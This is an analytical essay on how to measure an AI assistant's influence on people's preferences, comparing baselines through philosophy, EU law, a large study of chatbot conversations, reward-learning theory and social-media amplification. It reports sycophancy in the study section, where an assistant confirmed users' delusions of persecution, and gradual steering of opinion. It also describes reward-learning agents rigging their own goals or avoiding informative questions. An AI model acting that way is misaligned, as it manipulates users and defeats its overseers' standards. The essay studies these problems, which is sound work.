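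A better objection, based on Noggle's norm for attention, is that the assistant made the person dwell too much on one side. "Too much" has to mean more than under some fairer selection of facts. Three facts on each side looks fair here only because the example stipulates that there are six. Hundreds of facts bear on a real toll, and giving both sides equal time would mislead people if the evidence strongly favoured one of them. An auditor therefore needs a view of what a fair assistant would have said. That is the same non-steering assistant used to get the figure of 58 in the invented year, so the test of conduct still relies on the drift baseline.

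Every assistant has to select something, so one might argue that selection can't be wrong in itself. Defenders of nudges make a similar point about surgeons, who must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example works because the man shoves his rival on purpose. It helps less with a language model, whose habits of selection may come from training that nobody designed to favour tolls.

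### The history of a desire

Another kind of process standard concerns how a person's wants developed, not what the influencer did. John Christman proposed one in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that impair it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on how it developed.

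Christman's test is stricter than asking people whether they are glad of a change. Bob, who is turned into a conspiracy theorist by the system in Carroll and colleagues' example, values his new interest enormously. The test also has him consider that a program gave him the interest because doing so raised its score. His desire fails if that disgusts him and passes if he doesn't mind, unless something has impaired his reflection, and conspiracy theories often include an explanation of why the believer's former self couldn't see the truth. To call Bob impaired, we need a standard of adequate reflection. Christman keeps his standard undemanding to avoid assuming a view of what people should want, but a low standard will approve more desires like Bob's.

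The test also contains a counterfactual, since most people never examine how their desires form. The counterfactual is modest because we only need to imagine the person learning the true history of one desire. This makes it closer to Yudkowsky's short distance than to full ideal reflection.

Nora Ammann applied a related idea to AI in a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem. People's values are always changing, often for the better, so she asks what makes a change legitimate. She judges a change by its process, especially by how far the person takes an active part in it and can still redirect it. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and could also prevent legitimate ones, which is close to lock-in. However, participation comes in degrees, so someone must decide how much is enough. People can also redirect only the changes they notice, so this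 test is hard to apply to a year of steering that moved someone a point or two at a time.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to test the claim empirically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that also suggests manipulation need not reduce autonomy. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend's conduct seems open to some criticism even though it supports her own choice. An empirical test of whether it made her more or less autonomous would have to compare her with someone whose friend kept quiet, which is the absence baseline.

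### A law that asks for both

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, in Article 5(1)(a), depends on both the technique a system uses and its effects. The technique must be a forbidden one, and it must distort behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban also requires a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken" and actual or likely harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as defining harmful manipulation primarily by its outcomes. That understates the condition about technique, because a harmful system that used no forbidden technique would fall outside this ban, but the paper is right that a manipulative technique isn't enough by itself.

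Read literally, the "otherwise" condition can excuse a lie. Suppose the 4 points of steering in the invented year came from a made-up statistic, and the person then votes for the policy because their support is above 50. They would also have voted for it without the lie, at 58, so the lie changed no decision. The condition also fails in cases of overdetermination. If two assistants each tell a lie that would have been enough to change someone's vote, neither lie meets the condition by itself.

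The wording comes from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which generally asks how a practice would affect an average consumer. This counterfactual is easier to apply because a court needn't find out what a particular customer would have done, but it replaces a fact about that customer with a legal standard. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. They explain manipulation partly as leading people to decisions they might not have made had they been fully aware of the influences on them. This is another baseline, because a person who sees through a technique may decide differently from one who never encounters it.

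National authorities handle enforcement, and since August 2025 they have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although several member states were late in naming an authority. To impose a fine, a regulator must prove the technique, its effect on a decision and the harm, and only the first of these depends solely on what the company did.

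### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply something like a process standard to real conversations. The researchers, from Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude) and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

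A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates a risk whether or not the doctor abuses it. One Claude model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. If a rating was moderate or severe, the stronger model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which the researchers call *actualized* disempowerment.

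| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over value-laden decisions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but the sample is large, and 0.048% of it is roughly 720 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The most common route to distorted beliefs was flattering agreement with what users already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them the evidence was conclusive.

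On conversations that people had also rated, the stronger model's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates, and they studied only one company's product.

### Where the coding rules draw the line

The count of zero for value judgements depends heavily on how the researchers defined "actualized" distortion. A case counted only if the user adopted a moral view from the AI and then, in the same conversation, expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. A user whom Claude persuaded to adopt a new moral outlook could not count if they were delighted with it. The rules did not require regret for false beliefs, since a rater can check those against the facts. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs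 still held them, so requiring regret there too would have removed most of those cases from the count. The researchers say that finding no actualized value distortion is not evidence that there was none.

Users' ratings give another reason to distrust approval as a test. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher approval rate than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false.

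The rules for actualized value distortion also list changes that don't count. One is "appropriate moral correction", in which the AI corrects a factual misunderstanding and the user changes a position that was based on it. Another is clarifying values that the user already held but had not fully examined. Both exclusions are reasonable, and both rely on a prior judgment about which influence is good.

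Suppose someone opposes a toll as unfair to the poor and wrongly believes that most poor households own cars. The assistant corrects this belief, and the person drops the objection. Under the rules, this counts as a correction whether their opposition fell by 3 points or by 30. A critic might say that fairness to the poor people who do drive still matters, and that the assistant talked the person out of a sound principle. The definition of "appropriate" settles that dispute before anyone reads the transcript.

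The baseline problem also arises with clarification, because a rater can't tell whether a user discovered a value or acquired it without knowing what the user valued beforehand, including values the user hadn't yet noticed. The rules suggest listening for "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". That is sensible advice, but good persuaders often leave people feeling that they decided for themselves.

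Sharma and colleagues try not to favour any particular set of values. In their example of someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest, an AI could disempower the person by pressing them to put the economy above the environment "or vice versa". But their rules favour a particular way of forming values. If a user asks whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates, and the AI says that it was disrespectful, the exchange is rated as having mild distortion potential. If the AI instead asks what matters to the user, the rating is none. People brought up to seek a straight answer from an elder may think the first reply is better. The rules are published, so anyone who disagrees can change what counts as distortion potential and rate other conversations on that basis.

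### Conduct that passes every week

The study's strength is that it measures conduct directly, so anyone can apply the same rules to another company's chatbot, or to next year's model, without finding people who have never used a chatbot. A developer can also test a model before releasing it, when there are no effects on the public to measure. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for recording how often a model uses manipulative tactics as well as what happens to the people who talk to it. They found that the frequency of these tactics does not consistently predict how much people change, so the two need separate measurements.

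A count of bad conversations doesn't measure the amount of influence, and it can miss influence that builds up slowly. An assistant might talk to someone about a policy once a week, each time mentioning one more true point in favour and raising the person's support by 0.4 points. Over a year, support would rise by nearly 21 points, but a rater who read any of the 52 conversations would find an accurate, polite answer to a question and pass it. If a second assistant told an obvious lie every week and nobody believed it, the rater would fail all 52 of its conversations.

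Sharma and colleagues recognise that small distortions can compound over time, and compare this to the way people can lose themselves in a relationship over decades. But privacy restrictions limited them to studying single conversations, and their rules give no weight to an AI merely agreeing with a user's value judgements. In one example, a user criticises a colleague several times and the AI says each time that the concerns seem valid. They rate this as having no distortion potential. If the same user returned with the same complaint every day for a month, mild irritation could turn into settled contempt, and each day's transcript might still get the lowest rating.

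Christman's test is more likely to catch this because it requires people to consider the whole history of a desire. Someone who read all 52 conversations in one sitting might well feel steered. But to find out whether they were, and by how much, they would have to know how their support would have changed if the assistant had also mentioned the points against.

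## The argument that no baseline is neutral

An assistant that mentioned the points on both sides would influence people too, and so would the newspapers they might read instead. Sceptics conclude that there is no neutral situation to compare anyone with, and that a researcher who reports "4 points of steering" is merely expressing a preference for one set of influences over another. They give three arguments. The first is that influence makes people who they are, so there is no earlier self to measure from. The second is that anyone who offers a choice has to present it somehow, so nobody can abstain from influence. The third is that past influence has already shaped every situation a researcher could observe.

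### People whom power has formed

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, described his previous twenty years' work as a history of how "human beings are made subjects". He used "subject" to mean both a person under someone else's control and a person tied to an identity by their own conscience and self-knowledge. In the second sense, power supplies the categories in which people understand themselves, rather than diverting a person who is already formed. For example, people learned to think of themselves as having a "sexuality".

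Foucault traced this kind of power to the Christian pastor, who had to know the inside of people's minds to guide them to salvation. Around the eighteenth century, he argued, it spread to the state, medicine, families, schools and employers, which aimed at health and security in this world instead. If he is right, people who look inward for what they wanted before anyone influenced them are using a habit of self-examination they learned from such institutions.

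The American political scientist Clarissa Hayward brought a similar argument to the debate that Dahl and Lukes had started. In *De-Facing Power* (1998), she rejects the view of power as an instrument the powerful use to alter the "independent or authentic" action of the powerless, because she thinks the idea of freedom behind it is unsustainable. She instead defines power as a network of social boundaries that limit what is possible for everyone, including the powerful. In her later book of the same title (2000), she complains that Dahl's critics attacked almost every part of his answer but hardly ever questioned whether he had asked the right question.

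Like Bradshaw's objection to Lukes, this argument rules out using the self before influence as a baseline, but it doesn't rule out comparing people who have all been influenced. Hayward's own research compared an inner-city school with one in a rich suburb. Both schools shape their pupils, but in different ways that a researcher can study. She also denies that her view makes all social relations equivalent. In *Power and freedom*, the book's last chapter, Hayward (2000) suggests asking how a particular relation affects people's capacity to help shape it.

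Her exchange with Lukes shows that she still relies on a kind of counterfactual. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) discusses the shortage of decent housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. Factories and middle-class white families had moved away, taking tax revenue with them, but nobody had coordinated their departure. Lukes speaks of power only where identifiable agents could have made a difference. Hayward wants to criticize any constraint that is "significant, inegalitarian, and remediable", whoever caused it, and she points to rules that let each municipality control its own land and spend its taxes only on its own residents. When she calls the shortage remediable, she implies that other rules would have a different result. She can compare the two sets of rules without imagining a resident whom nobody has ever influenced.

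Foucault's argument raises a more serious difficulty about the scale of measurement. If influence supplies the categories people think in, two versions of a person may not mean the same thing by the same answer. Suppose one twin grows up in a monastery and the other in a secular city, and each rates their religiousness at 60 out of 100. The difference between their scores is zero, which plainly misdescribes what their upbringings did. A researcher could compare something else, such as how often each twin prays, but there may be no behaviour that has the same meaning in both lives. If there isn't one, the sceptic is right that the difference between the twins has no size.

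### Someone has to arrange the choices

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the argument that some arrangement is unavoidable famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A school cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and the order affects what children eat. This is true whether the manager puts the fruit first, puts the cake first or chooses the order at random.

A hypothetical pension scheme illustrates the problem with the idea of an uninfluenced choice. The employer can print the enrolment form in three ways.

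| Form | Share of staff who join |
|---|---|
| The "join" box is already ticked | 80% |
| Staff must tick "yes" or "no" | 65% |
| The "join" box is blank, and staff who do nothing stay out | 45% |

The ticked box raises membership by 15 percentage points compared with a forced choice and by 35 compared with a blank box. The forced choice also enrols staff who would rather not have thought about pensions, so it isn't neutral either, though it may look neutral because it makes people decide. Like the employer, an AI assistant has no neutral option, because declining to discuss politics leaves its users to whatever else they read.

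So an influencer can't defend itself by claiming to have left people alone, and its critics can't reasonably demand that it leave them alone. However, the argument relies on measured differences. We only know that the order of food or a pre-ticked box matters because people choose differently under different arrangements. Anyone who denied that such differences can be measured would lose the reason for thinking the manager's decision is important.

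The need for some arrangement also doesn't justify every arrangement. An employer that chooses the form by coin toss hasn't chosen the direction of its effect, but one that tests all three forms and uses the one that minimizes its own contributions has.

### Baselines with a history

The argument from past influence has become prominent in disputes about social media. Critics say that platforms "amplify" some content, usually meaning that the algorithm gives it more reach than a neutral one would. A common candidate for neutral is a feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. But users chose those accounts partly from the platform's suggestions and search results.

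Suppose a platform has 100 accounts that post equally often, and for years it has recommended ten of them to every new user. Without the recommendations, those ten would fill 10% of a newest-first feed. Because so many users followed the recommended accounts, they fill 30%. The platform's ranking algorithm then raises their share to 36%. Their amplification is 1.2 (36/30) relative to the newest-first feed, which is the usual baseline, but 3.6 (36/10) relative to a history without the recommendations. If the platform changed the ranking to reduce their share to 27%, the usual measure would fall to 0.9, wrongly suggesting that the platform disadvantages the accounts it has favoured most.

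Replacing one component of a system leaves its past effects on the rest of the system in place. Users still have the accounts they followed and the habits they formed, and the available videos are as biased as before. Experiments that swap one feed for another measure what the swap changes while these effects remain.

But the example also shows how to describe the two influences separately. The ranking adds 6 percentage points, given the accounts that people now follow, and the old recommendations account for another 20 points. The platform could estimate the second figure, at least roughly, by withholding recommendations from a random group of new users and waiting. Those users would still see posts by people who had adapted to the old system, so the estimate would cover only the recommendations withheld from them, not the platform's whole history.

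### Preferences that appear when someone asks

All three arguments depend on people already having preferences for influence to shape. Psychologists have found that people often don't have a settled preference until someone asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B but value B more highly when they judge each separately. Slovic later wrote about the "construction" of preferences, in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

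Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this undermines the practice of training AI systems on people's ratings of their responses. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. On three occasions, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0.

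In PRISM, one of two datasets Ghafouri and colleagues studied, about 20% of closely matched pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. In the other, PluriHarms, people who rated two prompts with the same meaning gave them scores more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one at the time in 14. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, and depend on the researchers' judgement of which exchanges anyone could have a view about.

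They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would train better models. They also accept that many preferences are genuine, and propose recognising them by whether they last, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict the person's behaviour.

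For someone measuring influence, unstable answers are partly noise. A person who might answer 10 or 100 can appear to move by 90 points when nothing has happened, so a change in one person's score proves little. Group averages are much more stable. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the averages of two random groups of 100 people has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point effect.

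If people construct their preferences as they answer, the measured effect may depend on the question, and larger samples don't solve this problem. Suppose that an assistant raises support for a toll from 40 to 43 when the survey calls it a charge on drivers, but from 60 to 72 when the survey calls it funding for cleaner streets. The increases of 3 and 12 are both correct, and there is no true figure independent of the wording. A claim about influence therefore has to specify the question as well as the baseline. And if people have no preference about the toll, the assistant has changed their answers without changing what they want.

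### What the sceptics would need to show

Even if no baseline is free of influence, it doesn't follow that no difference can be measured. That conclusion also requires the premise that a difference can be measured only from a point that nothing has influenced, which is false. Everyone in a randomised trial has already been influenced by parents, schooling and a lifetime of advertising. Random assignment gives both groups the same mixture of these influences on average, so the difference between the groups shows what the treatment added.

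Participants' past may still affect the size of the difference. An assistant that moves most people by 12 points might produce a shift of only 2 points in a population that had already heard all its arguments. A trial in one population can't show what the assistant would do in another, let alone in people without a past. This limits where the figure applies but doesn't make it meaningless.

The sceptics mostly don't supply the missing premise. Foucault's claim that pastoral power spread in the eighteenth century compares two periods, neither of which was free of power. Hayward explicitly wants to distinguish between power relations, and Thaler and Sunstein need measured differences to make their case. The critics of amplification come closest, because if the definition requires a neutral algorithm and none exists, nothing satisfies it. But that is a reason to drop the word "neutral". The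 ranking in the example still adds 6 points to the favoured accounts' share compared with a newest-first feed.

We can't call the 6 points unfair simply because they take the ten accounts above 30%. That would assume that the accounts ought to have 30%, a share the platform's own recommendations produced. The sceptics are right that using a situation as a baseline doesn't show that things ought to be that way. The same applies to the random feed that Carroll and colleagues called natural.

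### An influencer that shapes its own baseline

Random assignment works because the treatment doesn't alter the comparison group. Measuring influence is harder when the influencer can alter the baseline itself, as the opening statement altered the judge's prior. A researcher can recover the influence this hides by measuring the baseline earlier, but this doesn't help if a system continuously learns what people want from the same people it influences.

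Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what such a learner must be unable to do. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Being a banker is the easier goal to satisfy and scores 10 for a child who wants it, while being a doctor scores 1 for a child who wants that. A child who maximises the final score would therefore rather learn that they want to be a banker.

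Let $\pi$ be the learner's policy, $h$ a complete history of what it did and observed, and $R$ the reward function it ends up with. The learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

is the same for every policy, at the outset and from every later point. The learner then can't push the result in a preferred direction on average. The process is *uninfluenceable* if, in addition, we can write

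$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ is the way the world is. In other words, facts about the world determine the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the learner's history matters only as evidence about those facts.

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents would answer.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Process |
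|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

When the child knows that the parents disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child can't make banking the more likely answer by choosing a particular parent, but the choice still matters. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No fact about that world could make both of them correct, so the child isn't discovering a goal that was already there. If the parents always agree, the choice of parent doesn't matter, and the child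 does learn something by asking.

A second example shows why it isn't enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will want White to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win. Looking only at the average misses this, just as looking only at the judge's average belief missed what the prosecutor had done.

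Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a small grid, where an agent moves around to find money, a stethoscope or a parent to ask. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking them because its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It went straight for the money, with an expected score of 4.9, but by the correct standard it earned −0.1. A company could benefit in the same way by deliberately not surveying its users about something.

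One remedy is to judge the agent by a standard from a world it can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write that reward itself, but it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if the instruction refers to what someone *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on. In the simulation, they used what the mother would say as the fixed standard. When both parents favoured medicine, the agent went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

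This standard isn't neutral. The mother may favour banking because of a film she once saw, and her answer counts only because the researchers chose her as the default. If they had chosen the father, a different career would have been correct whenever the two parents disagreed. The remedy therefore moves control of the standard from the learner to the designer. It also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

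Still, the condition is a useful replacement for neutrality. A baseline can measure what one influencer did even if it has been influenced itself, as long as that influencer can't change it.

### When the loop reaches everyone

Widespread use of language models could make even this condition hard to meet. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which models learn from what people write, influence what those people believe, and then learn from them again. In that paper, "lock-in" means a whole population settling on a belief that evidence can no longer shift, whereas in Bob's case it meant holding one person to earlier preferences.

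In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of traffic a toll would remove. The people keep making noisy measurements and combine them with the AI's estimate, which they weight by its reported precision times a trust factor $\lambda_2$. The AI forms its estimate from theirs, with a trust factor of $\lambda_1$ for each person. Both the people and the AI wrongly treat the estimates they receive as independent evidence. The AI's estimate already includes each person's own view, so people count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the resulting estimates.

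Each trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. With 100 people and trust factors of 0.05, this product is about 0.25, so the influence of old evidence fades. With trust factors of 0.2 it is about 4, so chance errors in the earliest measurements soon outweigh everything learned since. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and almost surely don't if it is greater. For 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 push the product past 1. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI can learn without people, both of which Qiu and colleagues recognise work against lock-in.

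They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played a hundred agents, whose opinions on four topics, including population decline and campaign finance, were taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an "authority" that the agents consulted in each round. They believed it was an expert, but it only summarised their own opinions. On every topic the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that such a loop can make language models converge when their instructions tell them how far to trust the authority, but it is weak evidence about people.

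For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and ChatGPT models on a free website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and scored how widely the concepts about morality, politics or religion were spread across the tree. This diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

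They also looked for sudden bends in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other causes would act more gradually. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test. To check this, they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six versions of this check pointed to lower diversity after new releases, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

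Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. Even if the new versions caused the drops, that wouldn't establish a loop, because a new model could narrow what people write about for reasons unrelated to what it learned from earlier users. People may also write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs.

The study's baseline is the trend just before each switch, and if there is a loop, earlier models had already shaped that trend. The comparison can still show what a new version adds, but not the models' total effect. A control group of people who never use an assistant may not help either. Suppose assistants raise their users' support for a policy by 12 points, and those users' conversations and articles raise everyone else's by 7. An accurate comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only 5 points.

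Researchers could instead use surveys from before chatbots became common, which no chatbot can have affected. But as those surveys age, they become a worse guide to what people would think today without chatbots.

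## Choosing the baseline to fit the question

Even an old survey can show how much opinion has changed since people answered it, so whether it makes a good baseline depends on what the researcher wants to know. One reply to the sceptics, then, is that a measure of influence needs a stated baseline but not a neutral one.

### Claims that name what they compare

"The assistant raised this person's support by 12 points" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the assistant is being compared with. A *contrastive claim* names that alternative. In the invented year, having the assistant rather than no assistant raised support by 12 points, and having it rather than an assistant that didn't steer raised support by 4. Both claims are true, and evidence could have shown either to be false.

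Write $I(A, B)$ for the change in average support when A happens rather than B. Differences in averages add up, so for any third situation C

$$I(A, C) = I(A, B) + I(B, C).$$

The 12 points are the 4 from steering plus the 8 from having a non-steering assistant rather than none. So a reader who prefers another baseline can convert the result to it, given the difference between the two baselines. Ratios convert by multiplication. In the earlier example of a platform with ten favoured accounts, the ranking multiplied their share of the feed by 1.2 and the old recommendations had multiplied it by 3, for a combined factor of 3.6. Distances can't be converted, because if A is 4 away from B and B is 8 away from C, A could be anything from 4 to 12 from C.

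Different people need different comparisons. If the rival assistant would have left the person at 61, the invented year gives these answers:

| Question | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer asks how two products differ | The rival assistant (61) | +1 |
| A regulator asks what the steering did | The same assistant without steering (58) | +4 |
| A researcher asks what assistants did | No assistants (50) | +12 |
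| A researcher asks how far opinion moved | Support in January (40) | +22 |

A buyer choosing between two assistants will use one of them anyway, so a world without assistants is irrelevant to the choice. A regulator who wants to hold a company responsible has to ask what the company should have done instead. The company may have had a duty not to steer its users, though it had no duty not to exist, so this choice of baseline depends on a view about what companies owe their users.

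A researcher who studies change over decades can use an old survey to describe the change. To say how much of it assistants caused, the researcher needs to estimate how newspapers, schools and rival technologies would have developed if there had been no assistants. That estimate will be much less certain than a comparison of two products, but a baseline that can be measured better would answer a different question.

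### What "amplification" could mean

The dispute over whether platforms "amplify" content shows what happens when people leave the alternative unstated. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, looked at proposed American and European laws that used the word and found that none of the drafts defined it precisely. They identified three common meanings:

- The content reached more people than it would have under some other design.
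- The platform showed the content to people.
- Users saw content they hadn't asked for, or couldn't tell why they were seeing it.

The second meaning of amplification needs no baseline, but a law against it would amount to a ban on the content. The third replaces the baseline with a test of users' control, which requires someone to decide what a person who searches for "politics" has asked for. One American bill dealt with this by exempting rankings that a reasonable user would understand, including chronological, alphabetical and random order.

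The first meaning is a claim about influence on what people see, and Twitter made it unusually easy to test. When the company introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological one. Researchers later measured amplification by dividing the reach of politicians' tweets in the algorithmic group by their reach in the chronological group. The results still depended on how they added up the tweets. Individual politicians' amplification was not associated with their party, but amplification could differ between parties as a whole.

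Most platforms have no such control group, and for some a chronological feed makes little sense. A list of every new video on YouTube, for example, would be useless to almost everyone. Chronological feeds also favour accounts that post often, and they have no defence against spam. Stray and colleagues therefore suggested that lawmakers drop the word "amplification" and make the contrastive claim that an item had a certain percentage more reach in one system than it would have had in another.

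A year later, in *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) kept the word "amplification" but defined *relative algorithmic amplification* as the change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, holding users' behaviour constant. A good measure must specify the content, the baseline algorithm and the period, count how often people saw the content rather than reacted to it, and separate the algorithm's effect from the users'. They say no baseline is universally correct or neutral, and comparing more than two algorithms is probably more useful.

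Holding behaviour constant is hard, because people respond to the algorithm. In some experiments they took three to six months to adapt. If a platform tests a new algorithm on half its users, those users still interact with the other half, whose behaviour may change too.

Holding users' behaviour constant makes sense for lawmakers who want to know what the algorithm does, but it would be a mistake when measuring influence over what people want. Suppose a new feed shows users 10% more gambling videos at first, and 40% more after six months because they have grown fond of them. With behaviour held constant, the measured increase is 10%. This leaves out the other 30 percentage points, which arise because the feed changed people's tastes, and that change is what a study of preferences is meant to measure.

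### A budget for influence

The choice of baseline can also decide what an AI system may do. In symbols, the caps that Kanwal and Tran place on $\Delta_\theta(t)$, the gap between a person's expected preferences and the baseline, are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t.$$

$B$ is the total budget, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap the system may cause at any one time. Suppose a regulator sets $B$ at 50 and $\delta_{\max}$ at 5 for the invented year and measures the gap once a month. If the baseline is a non-steering assistant and the gap grows evenly to 4 points, the monthly gaps add up to 26, so the assistant stays within both limits. If the baseline is having no assistant, the gap grows evenly to 12 points and the total is 78, so the same assistant exceeds both.

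Kanwal and Tran choose the baseline according to context, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor rather than with minimal intervention. Suppose a student's interest in mathematics would reach 60 points with the AI tutor, 55 with a human tutor and 32 with neither. The AI tutor's influence is 28 points compared with minimal intervention, but only 5 compared with a human tutor. Few people would want to forbid an AI tutor because it inspires slightly more interest than a good teacher does.

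But somebody has to interpret the context. Comparing an AI tutor with human tutors assumes that the human tutors' influence is acceptable, which would be wrong if they had been discouraging girls from studying mathematics. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline and both limits involve value judgments, and they leave all three open.

The second limit also does less than they intend. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline. With a cap of 5 points, an assistant may move someone 5 points in the first month, while one that moves them half a point a month will break the cap in the eleventh. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the gap grows each month.

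### Threats, offers and two baselines

Philosophers who study coercion have dealt with competing baselines for more than fifty years. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. To tell the two apart, we need a baseline for "worse" and "better". Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines in 1969. The *statistical* baseline is what would normally happen, and the *moral* baseline is what morality requires.

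Under both the statistical and the moral baseline, a robber who demands money at gunpoint is making a threat, because people don't normally get shot for keeping their wallets and nobody has the right to shoot them for it. The two baselines give different answers in a case from Nozick, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he won't beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave now performs some task. This is an offer under the statistical baseline, because the slave can escape a beating he would normally get, but a threat under the moral baseline, because the owner has no right to own him or beat him, and proposes to beat him if he refuses.

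Nozick used as the baseline whichever of the two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so he has received a threat. Critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains one problem with the statistical baseline, which Harry Frankfurt pointed out. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

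The same disagreement could arise over an AI assistant. Suppose a company's free assistant routinely slips sponsors' arguments into its answers, and the company proposes to stop this for anyone who pays £5 a month. Compared with what normally happens, the proposal is an offer to reduce the assistant's influence. But if the company owes all its users honest answers, and we use that as the baseline, the proposal is a threat to keep manipulating those who don't pay.

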